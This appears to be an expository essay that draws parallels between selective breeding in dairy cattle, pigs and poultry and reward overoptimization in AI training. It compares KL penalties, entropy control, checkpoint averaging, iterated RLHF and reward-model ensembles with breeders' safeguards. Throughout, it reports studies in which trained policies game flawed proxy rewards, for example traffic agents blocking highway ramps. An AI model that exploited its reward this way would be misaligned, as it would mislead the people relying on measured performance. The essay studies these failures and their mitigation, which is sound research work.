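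But Falconer's reversal requires selection for both traits, whereas selection on the proxy alone is enough in the model because the overrated answers start out rare. A rare gene version with large effects could cause the same reversal in a herd. It adds 2pq times the product of its effects on the two traits to their covariance. If it raises yield and harms fertility, this contribution is negative and grows about 25-fold as the gene version's frequency rises from 1% to 50%. But yield usually depends on thousands of genes with small effects, whereas a single kind of exploit can spread through a policy in one training run.

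Dairy cows also show that yield and fertility can compete for limited energy. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which a limit on KL divergence creates a similar trade-off. Once a policy reaches the limit, it can raise its proxy score further by exploiting errors more severely, but only if it does so less often or lets the quality of its other answers decline. They expect the policy to let quality decline, but they offer no measurements, so this parallel is more speculative than the others.

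The cause that Gao and colleagues emphasise, a reward model misjudging unfamiliar answers, resembles a genomic prediction that loses accuracy as the animals change, rather than a changing genetic correlation. In the hens, pigs and broilers, such predictions became less accurate but stayed better than chance, so progress from selecting on them would have slowed but not reversed. In the gold-model experiments, the true score fell, so among the highest-scoring answers the proxies must have tended to rank worse ones above better ones, a more serious failure than breeders have found in their predictions.

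### Measuring the correlation before and after training

Hidalgo and colleagues followed genetic correlations in pigs through successive periods. Pan and colleagues made an early attempt at something similar for reward optimization. They trained policies on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. In some of these tasks, they calculated the correlation between the flawed (proxy) reward and the true reward across 30 runs of the same policy, once when less than 1% of training was complete and again when the proxy reward was at its highest.

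The correlation between the proxy and true rewards was lower after training but usually still high. It was negative in only one task, a version of the traffic simulation that rewarded average speed. Even so, optimizing the proxy lowered the true reward in five of the nine cases, including some in which the correlation stayed positive.

This seems to contradict the covariance rule, under which the true score can fall only when its covariance with the proxy is negative. One reason may be that most of the comparisons were between larger and smaller models rather than between stages of one training run. In four cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain model size. For example, smaller traffic models let cars merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped them. A correlation among the runs of one policy can't be used to predict what a different policy would do.

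Luck may also have kept the correlation positive. In the pandemic simulation, a mild outbreak could improve both rewards whatever the policy did. Good feeding can hide a conflict between weight and fertility in the same way, so breeders estimate the genetic correlation. A developer can similarly compare several answers to the same prompt, because across different prompts, easy questions may get high scores on both measures and hide a conflict between them.

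Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the proxy reward against the true reward for individual situations and actions instead of whole runs. They report that the correlation was positive under the starting policy in all five settings and broke down after training on the proxy. These plots support their account more directly than Pan and colleagues' figures do. But a correlation is hard to interpret once a policy has settled on one exploit, because its outputs are then so similar that each reward scores them about the same. The average true reward is easier to interpret, and developers can estimate it by having people judge a sample of answers from each policy.

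## How do breeders protect variation and fitness, and do similar measures work in AI?

Breeders can protect fertility by selecting for it, and protect genetic variation by limiting how closely related the chosen parents are. They can also cross populations, use semen stored decades earlier, and keep updating their predictions. AI developers have a counterpart to each of these measures, and a few that breeders lack.

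### Putting fertility in the index

A breeder who wants to increase milk yield without reducing fertility can select cattle on an index that combines both traits, usually weighting each by its value to farmers.

Protecting fertility need not slow gains in yield much. Suppose a breeder knows every cow's genetic merit exactly and gives fertility just enough weight to stop it from falling. If the genetic correlation between yield and fertility is r_g, yield improves √(1 − r_g²) times as fast as it would under selection on yield alone. In Israeli cows, the correlation between protein yield and conception is −0.38, so protein yield would improve 92% as fast.

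In practice, protecting fitness sacrifices more of the gain in production, because breeders predict fertility less accurately than yield. In the simulation by Sánchez-Molano and colleagues, giving fitness a quarter of the weight cut the gain in production by 8% and slowed the decline in inherited merit for fitness by about a third. Weighting fitness and production equally halved the gain in production.

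### The recovery of dairy fertility

American Holsteins became less fertile when breeders selected for milk yield without also selecting for fertility. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* reports that yearly milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, while the time cows took to conceive increased by about 30 days. Researchers at the University of Minnesota kept an unselected line and a line selected for milk under the same conditions. Both traits followed the national trend in the selected line but did not change in the unselected line, so the decline in fertility was largely genetic.

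Breeders also favoured angular cows because they looked likely to give more milk. According to *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions*, this probably lowered fertility too, because thin cows conceive less easily.

Norway added fertility to its breeding index in 1972. *Reproductive performance of Norwegian cattle from 1985 to 2005* (Refsdal, 2007) reports that the share of cows that needed no further insemination within 60 days rose from 68.1% to 72.7%. Fertility was falling in many other countries at the time. The interval between calvings stayed at about 12.5 months because farmers waited longer before the first insemination. Refsdal attributes the improvement partly to the breeding programme, and also to better feeding advice and a fall in ketosis, a disease linked to energy shortage. Norwegian cows gave 6,541 kg of milk a year by 2005, far less than American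 cows, so the two countries' fertility records are hard to compare directly.

The United States followed in 2003 with daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of a bull's daughters that become pregnant in each 21-day period. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* reports that this rate has risen since 2000. The rise began before the 2003 change, and actual pregnancy rates improved more than the cows' genetic merit did, so better management must have contributed. Genes still made a difference in herds that managed all their cows alike. There, first-time mothers in the top quarter for predicted pregnancy rate conceived an average of 165 days after calving, compared with 195 days for those in the bottom quarter.

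Heifers' fertility recovered too. *Identification of Loci and Pathways Associated with Heifer Conception Rate* reports that the share of inseminated heifers that conceived fell from about 60% in 1950 to 52% in the early 2000s, then rose by 6 percentage points after heifer conception entered the index in 2014. *Validation of 46 loci associated with female fertility traits in cattle* also reports a 6% rise but dates it from 2010. If so, some of the rise came before the index changed.

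The Israeli data allow a clearer before-and-after comparison, because Weller and colleagues tracked genetic merit for conception separately from actual conception. Average merit fell by about 1.1 points between cows born in 1981 and those born in 2000, the year conception entered the index. By 2018 it had risen by 2.9 points. This was faster than the index weights predicted, which Weller and colleagues attribute partly to natural selection and to farmers' own preference for fertile bulls.

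This progress came despite the low heritability of fertility. *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle* reports heritabilities of 0.1% to 1.6% for the American measures, yet genetic merit for pregnancy rate improved over 15 years. Breeders can make up for a weak genetic signal by using large numbers of records.

Breeding for broader goals does mean giving up some yield. Nordic Red cattle have shorter calving intervals, less udder disease and fewer stillborn calves than Holsteins in Denmark, but they give less milk, fat and protein, according to *Genome-wide association study for female fertility in Nordic Red cattle*. In the United States, genomic selection has more than made up for this loss. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that the merit of American dairy cattle, measured in dollars across many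 traits, has risen by $85 a year since 2010, compared with $40 a year in the five years before.

### Rewards with several components

A developer can likewise train on a weighted sum of scores, such as scores for helpfulness and accuracy. By the covariance rule, each score then changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the sum, so putting enough weight on a score will stop it from declining. If the scores follow bell curves, the resulting loss of gain in the main score at a given KL divergence follows the same formula as in breeding. Keeping a second score from declining when it has a correlation of −0.5 with the main one reduces the main score's gain by 13%.

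Adding good components to a reward does not fix a bad one. In the traffic simulation where cars blocked the highway ramps, the reward already combined speed, acceleration and the distance between cars (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*). The true reward used the same weights and differed only in counting commuting time instead of speed.

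Fertility records are also harder to exploit than many AI rewards. They show whether a cow conceived, whereas a score for a trait like honesty usually comes from another learned model, which the policy can also exploit.

### A cap on relatedness

An index does nothing to stop inbreeding. In optimum contribution selection, breeders therefore decide how many offspring each candidate should have by solving this problem:

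maximize c′m, subject to ½c′Gc ≤ C

Here c lists each candidate's share of the next generation's parentage, m lists their predicted merits, and G contains the genetic relationship between every pair of candidates, including each candidate with itself. The expression c′m is the parents' average merit, and c′Gc is their average relationship, both weighted by contribution. Males and females each supply half of the parentage. Sánchez-Molano and colleagues set the cap, C, to 1 − (1 − ΔF)^t in generation t, which lets inbreeding rise at a chosen rate, ΔF.

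Suppose a breeder has three bulls with merits of 10, 9 and 7. The best two are full brothers, with a relationship of 0.5, and the third is unrelated to them. Splitting the matings equally between the best bull and the unrelated one gives an average merit of 8.5 and an average relationship of 0.50. Giving the best bull 40% of the matings, his brother 20% and the unrelated bull 40% improves both averages, to 8.6 and 0.44.

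The table shows the average change per generation between generations 6 and 20 of the simulation, in the simulation's own units. The first three schemes selected for production alone, while the last two gave production and fitness equal weight.

| Breeding scheme | Rise in inbreeding (percentage points) | Production | Inherited merit for fitness | Actual fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10%, no cap | 0.95 | +0.48 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
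| Inbreeding capped at 1% | 0.90 | +0.48 | −0.24 | −0.69 |
| Inbreeding capped at 0.5% | 0.47 | +0.46 | −0.23 | −0.47 |
| Capped at 0.5%, equal weights | 0.46 | +0.23 | +0.09 | −0.14 |
| Least inbreeding for a fixed gain, equal weights | 0.04 | +0.13 | +0.05 | +0.03 |

The 0.5% cap halved inbreeding and reduced production gain by 4%, although the reduction was 10% over the first five generations. The cap barely changed the inherited decline in fitness, because limiting relatedness does not correct a poor selection target. Actual fitness improved only when the breeder also selected for it, which made production improve much more slowly.

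Careful pairing could not replace the cap. When the least related parents were also mated with one another, inbreeding was lower for the first four generations but then rose as fast as under random mating.

### KL penalties and entropy control

A developer who maximizes average reward under a limit on KL divergence solves a problem similar to optimum contribution selection, which lets a herd change indefinitely as long as its members do not become too closely related. The KL limit instead restricts how far a policy can move from its starting point, even if its answers stay varied.

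A KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can make the final policy worse. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on small reward models, using a larger reward model to provide the true score. They made a quarter of the training labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. With a single reward model, the true score stopped falling only when the KL penalty had a weight of 0.2, and the final policy was then significantly worse than with a lighter penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that even a strong penalty may fail if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed.

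Controlling entropy is closer to what breeders do, because it targets variety directly. Developers can add an entropy bonus, loosen the upper clipping limit, or rebalance the updates themselves. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the third approach. It estimates whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then multiplies the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the others by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the two effects cancel. If some updates in a batch would lower entropy by 3 units and the rest would raise it by 1, λ is 0.5 and both effects become 1.5 units.

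They compared these methods on a 7-billion-parameter model and six sets of mathematical problems. Ordinary GRPO made eight updates from each batch of answers.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Pass@32 on 2024 AIME problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 45.5 | 59.8 |
| GRPO with one update per batch | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 50.1 |
| Looser upper clipping limit | 49.8 | 57.7 |
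| Balanced updates, one per batch | 52.4 | 62.4 |

Increasing entropy did not reliably produce more useful variety. With the bonus, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and the model solved fewer problems in 32 attempts than under ordinary GRPO. Making only one update per batch raised accuracy by 4.6 points even though entropy still collapsed, and balancing the updates added another 2.3 points. The researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its results on these same problems, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

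The two unbalanced versions of GRPO had the highest training reward. Developers who use a balanced version therefore give up some immediate progress on the measured score for the chance of doing better later, as breeders do when they cap relatedness.

### Crossing lines and averaging weights

Once a population has lost gene versions, a breeder has to bring them in from elsewhere. Crossing two unrelated lines also removes most inbreeding depression, though some of that benefit is temporary. At a gene where each line has fixed a different version, every first-generation calf carries one copy of each. If those calves mate with one another, only half of their offspring will carry both versions.

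Crossing can also produce a lasting new breed, such as the Norwegian Red, which breeders formed mainly from Norwegian, Finnish and Swedish cattle. *Level-biases in estimated breeding values* puts the breed's effective population size at about 240, more than twice the usual estimate for Holsteins, and reports that health and fertility make up a third of the breed's breeding goal.

Breeders can use stored semen from bulls that lived before the loss of variation, but those bulls also lack the genetic progress made since. If genetic improvement has added 60 kg of milk a year, a typical bull from 20 years ago is 1,200 kg behind today's average. His daughters would inherit half of that deficit and give 600 kg less milk than their contemporaries.

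A developer can recover lost variety by averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint. Dang and colleagues did this with small models that, during supervised fine-tuning, had become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many. With a suitable mixture, the averaged model beat the late checkpoint at one attempt and the early checkpoint at many. When they generated many answers to each problem and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model, an equally weighted average did 5–7% better than the late checkpoint.

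Reinforcement learning also reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model than from either the late checkpoint or an early one. So averaging had no evident short-term drawback in these tests. The usual alternative, making the model's choices more random, increases variety but lowers accuracy on a single attempt.

Crossbreeding gives a calf a random half of each parent's gene copies, whereas averaging two networks gives every weight a value between the two originals. Breeders gain most from crossing unrelated lines, but weight averaging generally works only for networks that share a starting point. Averaging therefore recovers variety that the model once had but cannot bring in anything from outside.

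### New judgments on current answers

Genomic predictions lose accuracy as the animals change, so breeders refit the prediction model with new records. Similarly, an AI developer can collect new human judgments on the current policy's answers and refit the reward model.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of iterated RLHF on a 410-million-parameter language model. In each round, they used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to compare pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They then fitted a much smaller proxy reward model to these comparisons and trained a policy on the proxy's scores.

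In the first round, the true score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at such distances when each round restarted from the original policy. This held even with a proxy fitted only to the newest comparisons, so fresh judgments helped without a larger dataset. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The gains shrank after the third round, and slight overoptimization remained.

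The starting point of each round also mattered. Continuing from the latest policy led to overoptimization again in the second round, and the average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Starting from weights between the round's original and trained policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. Returning to the original policy each time was most reliable. This discards the policy's progress and limits how far training can go. It still loses much less than a breeder would by restarting from old semen, because the new reward model keeps what it has learned from the judges.

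New judgments can also repair a reward that a person wrote by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested this in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato simulations. The method used judgments comparing the current policy's behaviour with a reference policy's to learn a correction to add to the flawed reward. The correction mainly lowered the value of behaviour that the original reward had overrated. The resulting policies outperformed the reference policy in all four simulations, but performance eventually fell with much longer training on the repaired insulin reward.

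Both studies used simulated judges that always had access to the true score. A real judge may keep making the same mistakes, whereas each new weight record in a chicken flock measures the bird directly. Refitting updates the reward model to match people's preferences among the new answers, but it doesn't correct mistakes in those preferences. In the short term, the new judgments also take time and money.

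### Distrusting the reward

Developers can also fit several reward models and distrust answers that the models score very differently. Coste and colleagues fitted five reward models to the same data, varying the random starting values and the order of the data. They then trained policies on the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose one answer scores 5 from all five models, while another scores 9 from four of them and 1 from the fifth. The second answer has the higher average, 7.4, but its lowest score is 1. Its variance is 10.24, and subtracting half of that from the average leaves about 2.3. The first answer gets 5 under both cautious methods, so it ranks higher.

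In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the cautious methods prevented overoptimization. With clean labels, the ensembles' final true scores were up to about 30% higher than those of single reward models, and with noisy labels they were up to 75% higher. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization, but it was only a twentieth as strong as the penalty a single reward model required, and it didn't notably reduce performance.

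An ensemble of reward models can't detect an error that all its members share, and shared errors are likely when the members learn from the same judgments. It also requires running several reward models during training. When Wolf and colleagues averaged the scores of reward models from successive rounds, the smaller models did no better than the latest one used alone, though larger models benefited more from averaging.

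Liu and colleagues go further and train against the worst plausible reward. They assume only that the true reward has a known correlation, r, with the proxy under the starting policy. For each policy, they calculate which reward consistent with this would make it look worst, and then choose the policy with the best result in that worst case. If the proxy gain is P standard deviations, the guaranteed true gain is

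rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

where χ² is the measure of distance that Laidlaw and colleagues used. With an r of 0.9, a P of 1 and a χ² of 1.72, the guarantee is 0.53 standard deviations, slightly better than the 0.48 from Laidlaw's formula.

In simulations and a language-model test, this method had better worst-case results than earlier methods and similar true rewards. But nobody knows the right value of r in practice, and the worst-case results leave out behaviour that the starting policy never produced, where a proxy is least trustworthy. The method also gives up gains that it cannot guarantee, some of which would have been real.

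Rewards for novelty address the loss of variety. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained models without an answer key, treating the most common answer to each problem as correct. This can make a model repeat its own mistakes. They therefore added a bonus for unusual reasoning, but kept it small enough that every response with the most common answer still scored higher than any other response.

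The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the 2024 AIME problems and tested on those from 2025.

| Training | Correct on one attempt (%) | Correct within 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 30.0 |
| Majority reward alone | 4.6 | 18.5 |
| With an entropy bonus and looser clipping | 15.9 | 37.4 |
| With a novelty reward as well | 17.1 | 42.0 |

Most of the improvement here came from the entropy bonus and looser clipping. Novelty mattered more when the researchers trained on another set of problems, raising the share of 2024 AIME problems solved within 16 attempts from 27.0% to 43.2%. The full method lowered single-attempt accuracy in only one of 30 comparisons with the majority reward alone, by one percentage point.

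### Traits nobody measures

A selection index protects a trait it omits only by luck, when that trait is correlated with one it includes. According to Groen Kennisnet, a Dutch educational site, breeders usually notice damage to omitted traits only afterwards, because it spreads slowly and people get used to it. In the 1980s it became clear that fast growth was causing metabolic disease in broilers, and that laying hens were breaking more bones because so much of their calcium went into eggs.

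Even a trait in the index may be a poor proxy. Daughter pregnancy rate can rise because cows ovulate sooner after calving, need fewer inseminations, or show clearer signs of heat, according to *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes*. A breeder who selects on the rate alone can't tell which has improved.

The pandemic simulation has the same problem. Its flawed reward included infections, the severity of restrictions and how abruptly they changed, but left out the political cost of lockdowns, which the true reward weighted as heavily as infections. A policy trained on the flawed reward kept strict lockdowns in place even when infections were low. Changing the weights on the three included components would not have added a measure of political cost.

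Judging whole outcomes can help because a person may dislike a result without being able to say which component is missing from the reward. The comparisons Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used reflected political cost, which the original reward omitted, so the learned correction could account for it. But judges must be able to see the harm, and a rater who reads one answer at a time may not notice a problem that emerges over months of use.

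Once breeders notice the harm, how easily they can reverse it depends on the variation that remains. Selection for large lambs had made difficult births common in Texel sheep, and selecting against such births reduced them. In Belgian White-and-Blue cattle, caesarean births became almost standard, and Groen Kennisnet expects that reversing this will take many generations. One reason is that nearly all of these cattle carry two inactive copies of the myostatin gene, so breeders have few animals with a working copy to select. An AI developer can reload an earlier checkpoint, but needs a reward that measures the harm before training again.
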